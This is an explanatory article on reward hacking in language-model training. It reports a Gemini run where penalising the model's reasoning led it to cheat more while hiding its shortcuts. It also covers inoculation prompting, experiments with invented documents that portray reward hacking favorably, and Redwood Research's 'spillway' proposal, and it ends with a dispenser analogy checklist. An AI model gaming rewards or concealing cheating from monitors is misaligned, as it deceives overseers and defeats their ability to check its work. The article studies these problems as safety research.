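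Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

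Suppose shortcuts rose by 26 percent, in line with the features. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned 89 and left out 11. By the end there were 126, of which it mentioned 80 and left out 46. Someone counting mentions would have seen them fall by about 10 percent while cheating rose by a quarter, and someone searching for suspicious words would have seen a much bigger apparent improvement.

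Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The drawback is that developers sometimes have to read about cheating without acting on it directly, though they can still use what they read to find and patch the loophole.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

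Developers who use inoculation prompting assume that a model will find some loopholes, and they try to limit what else it learns from them. During training, they add an instruction saying that the shortcut is acceptable in this case. Using the shortcut then counts as following instructions, so training is less likely to strengthen a general tendency to cheat or deceive. The developers later leave the instruction out.

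Inoculation prompting worked in Jose and Stastny's experiment. The models still learned to cheat on the programming problems, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. In an earlier replication of this kind of experiment, Golechha, Black and Bloom found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of tasks, so it is still unclear when the method is reliable.

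Even when the method works, it addresses only the side effects. The model has still practised the shortcut and may use it after training. The instruction can also make a model learn the shortcut sooner. Because the instruction appears in every training task, a model may learn to cheat while ignoring it, in which case the instruction no longer explains the behaviour.

Jose and Stastny also tried to train the same idea into models before reinforcement learning, so that developers wouldn't have to add it to every task. They used about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The training seemed to work. The models' answers were favorable to reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, and to their own cheating. But after the models learned to cheat in reinforcement learning, they became more misaligned than models that had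 never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

Another set of documents, which linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, did steer what the model learned. Models that later learned to cheat relied more on consequences when reasoning about ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They caution that developers might get different results with more documents or another model.

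### The spillway proposal

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving a model a fairly harmless motive for cheating before reinforcement learning begins, so that training strengthens that motive instead of a more dangerous one. The name comes from a dam's spillway, which safely releases excess water before it can damage the dam.

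The motive would be a desire to score well on the current task, by whatever standard the developers describe. Many students want good grades in this way and lose interest in an assignment once their grade is certain. In training, this desire would explain any cheating. In use, developers would tell the model that it gets the maximum score whatever it does, much as in the proposal for guaranteed rewards. The model would then gain nothing by cheating and could act on its other motives. This works only if the model believes the developers' promise and cares about its score only on the current task.

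Redwood Research lists several ways this could go wrong. A model that finds score-seeking acceptable may cheat earlier and more often in training. Some cheating may be a reflex that a guaranteed score would not stop. The desire for a high score could crowd out better motives, leaving little to guide the model once that desire is satisfied. The model might also stop trying hard, because it learned its skills in pursuit of a score.

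The post reports no results, only that experiments are under way. Jose and Stastny's findings are relevant because the post suggests training on invented documents as one way to instil the motive. Linking score-seeking with harmless traits might be feasible, because that would be a new association. But the plan also depends on weakening the existing link between cheating and worse behaviour, which their documents failed to do. This failure counts against using invented documents to instil the motive, but other methods might still work.

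### A checklist, applied to the dispenser that pays by weight

The order of these steps matters because a mistake in the payout can make every later repair much more expensive. In the example, the owner wants fewer cigarette butts in a square, and the machine releases one peanut for every 5 g of deposits.

1. Write down the goal and what must not get worse. The owner wants fewer butts on the ground. The birds should also leave the ashtrays alone and stay healthy, and if nobody can show that handling butts is safe for them, the owner should choose another kind of litter.

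2. Time the easiest ways to earn the reward. A pebble earns a peanut in 5 seconds, and butts take 25 minutes to earn one. No bird that discovers pebbles has any reason to go on collecting butts.

3. Correct the payout before adding penalties. The owner could install a camera and pay one peanut for each butt it recognises. If the camera accepts 95 percent of butts, the break-even rate for pebbles rises from one in 300 to 7.9 percent, which a decent camera might achieve.

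4. Add a sensor that makes different mistakes. The scale is useful here after all. If the machine pays only for objects between 0.12 and 0.4 g, it rejects 5 g pebbles, and also most used filters that a bird has torn in half. It can't reject a twig of the right weight, and it may turn away a butt that is heavy with rain. A scale this sensitive will also cost more.

5. Test each kind of substitute separately. Twigs are now the main worry, because only the camera can reject them. If the machine turns away 300 cigarette-sized twigs in a row, its false-accept rate for them is probably below 1 percent. If it accepts many, the owner should improve the camera before any bird finds out.

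6. Compare honest earnings with the alternatives. Butts should bring a bird more food per hour than the rest of the square does, and twigs should bring less. The owner should repeat the comparison as the ground gets cleaner, and switch the machine off when butts become so scarce that twigs would pay better.

7. Limit the losses from a trick that nobody has thought of. A cap on the peanuts the machine releases each day will do this, although it will also turn away honest birds on a busy day.

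8. Keep one measurement out of the reward. Once a week, someone should count the butts on the ground, both in this square and in a similar one without a dispenser, and sort through a random handful from the box. If the box keeps filling but the square gets no cleaner than the other one, the owner should turn the machine off and go back to step 2.
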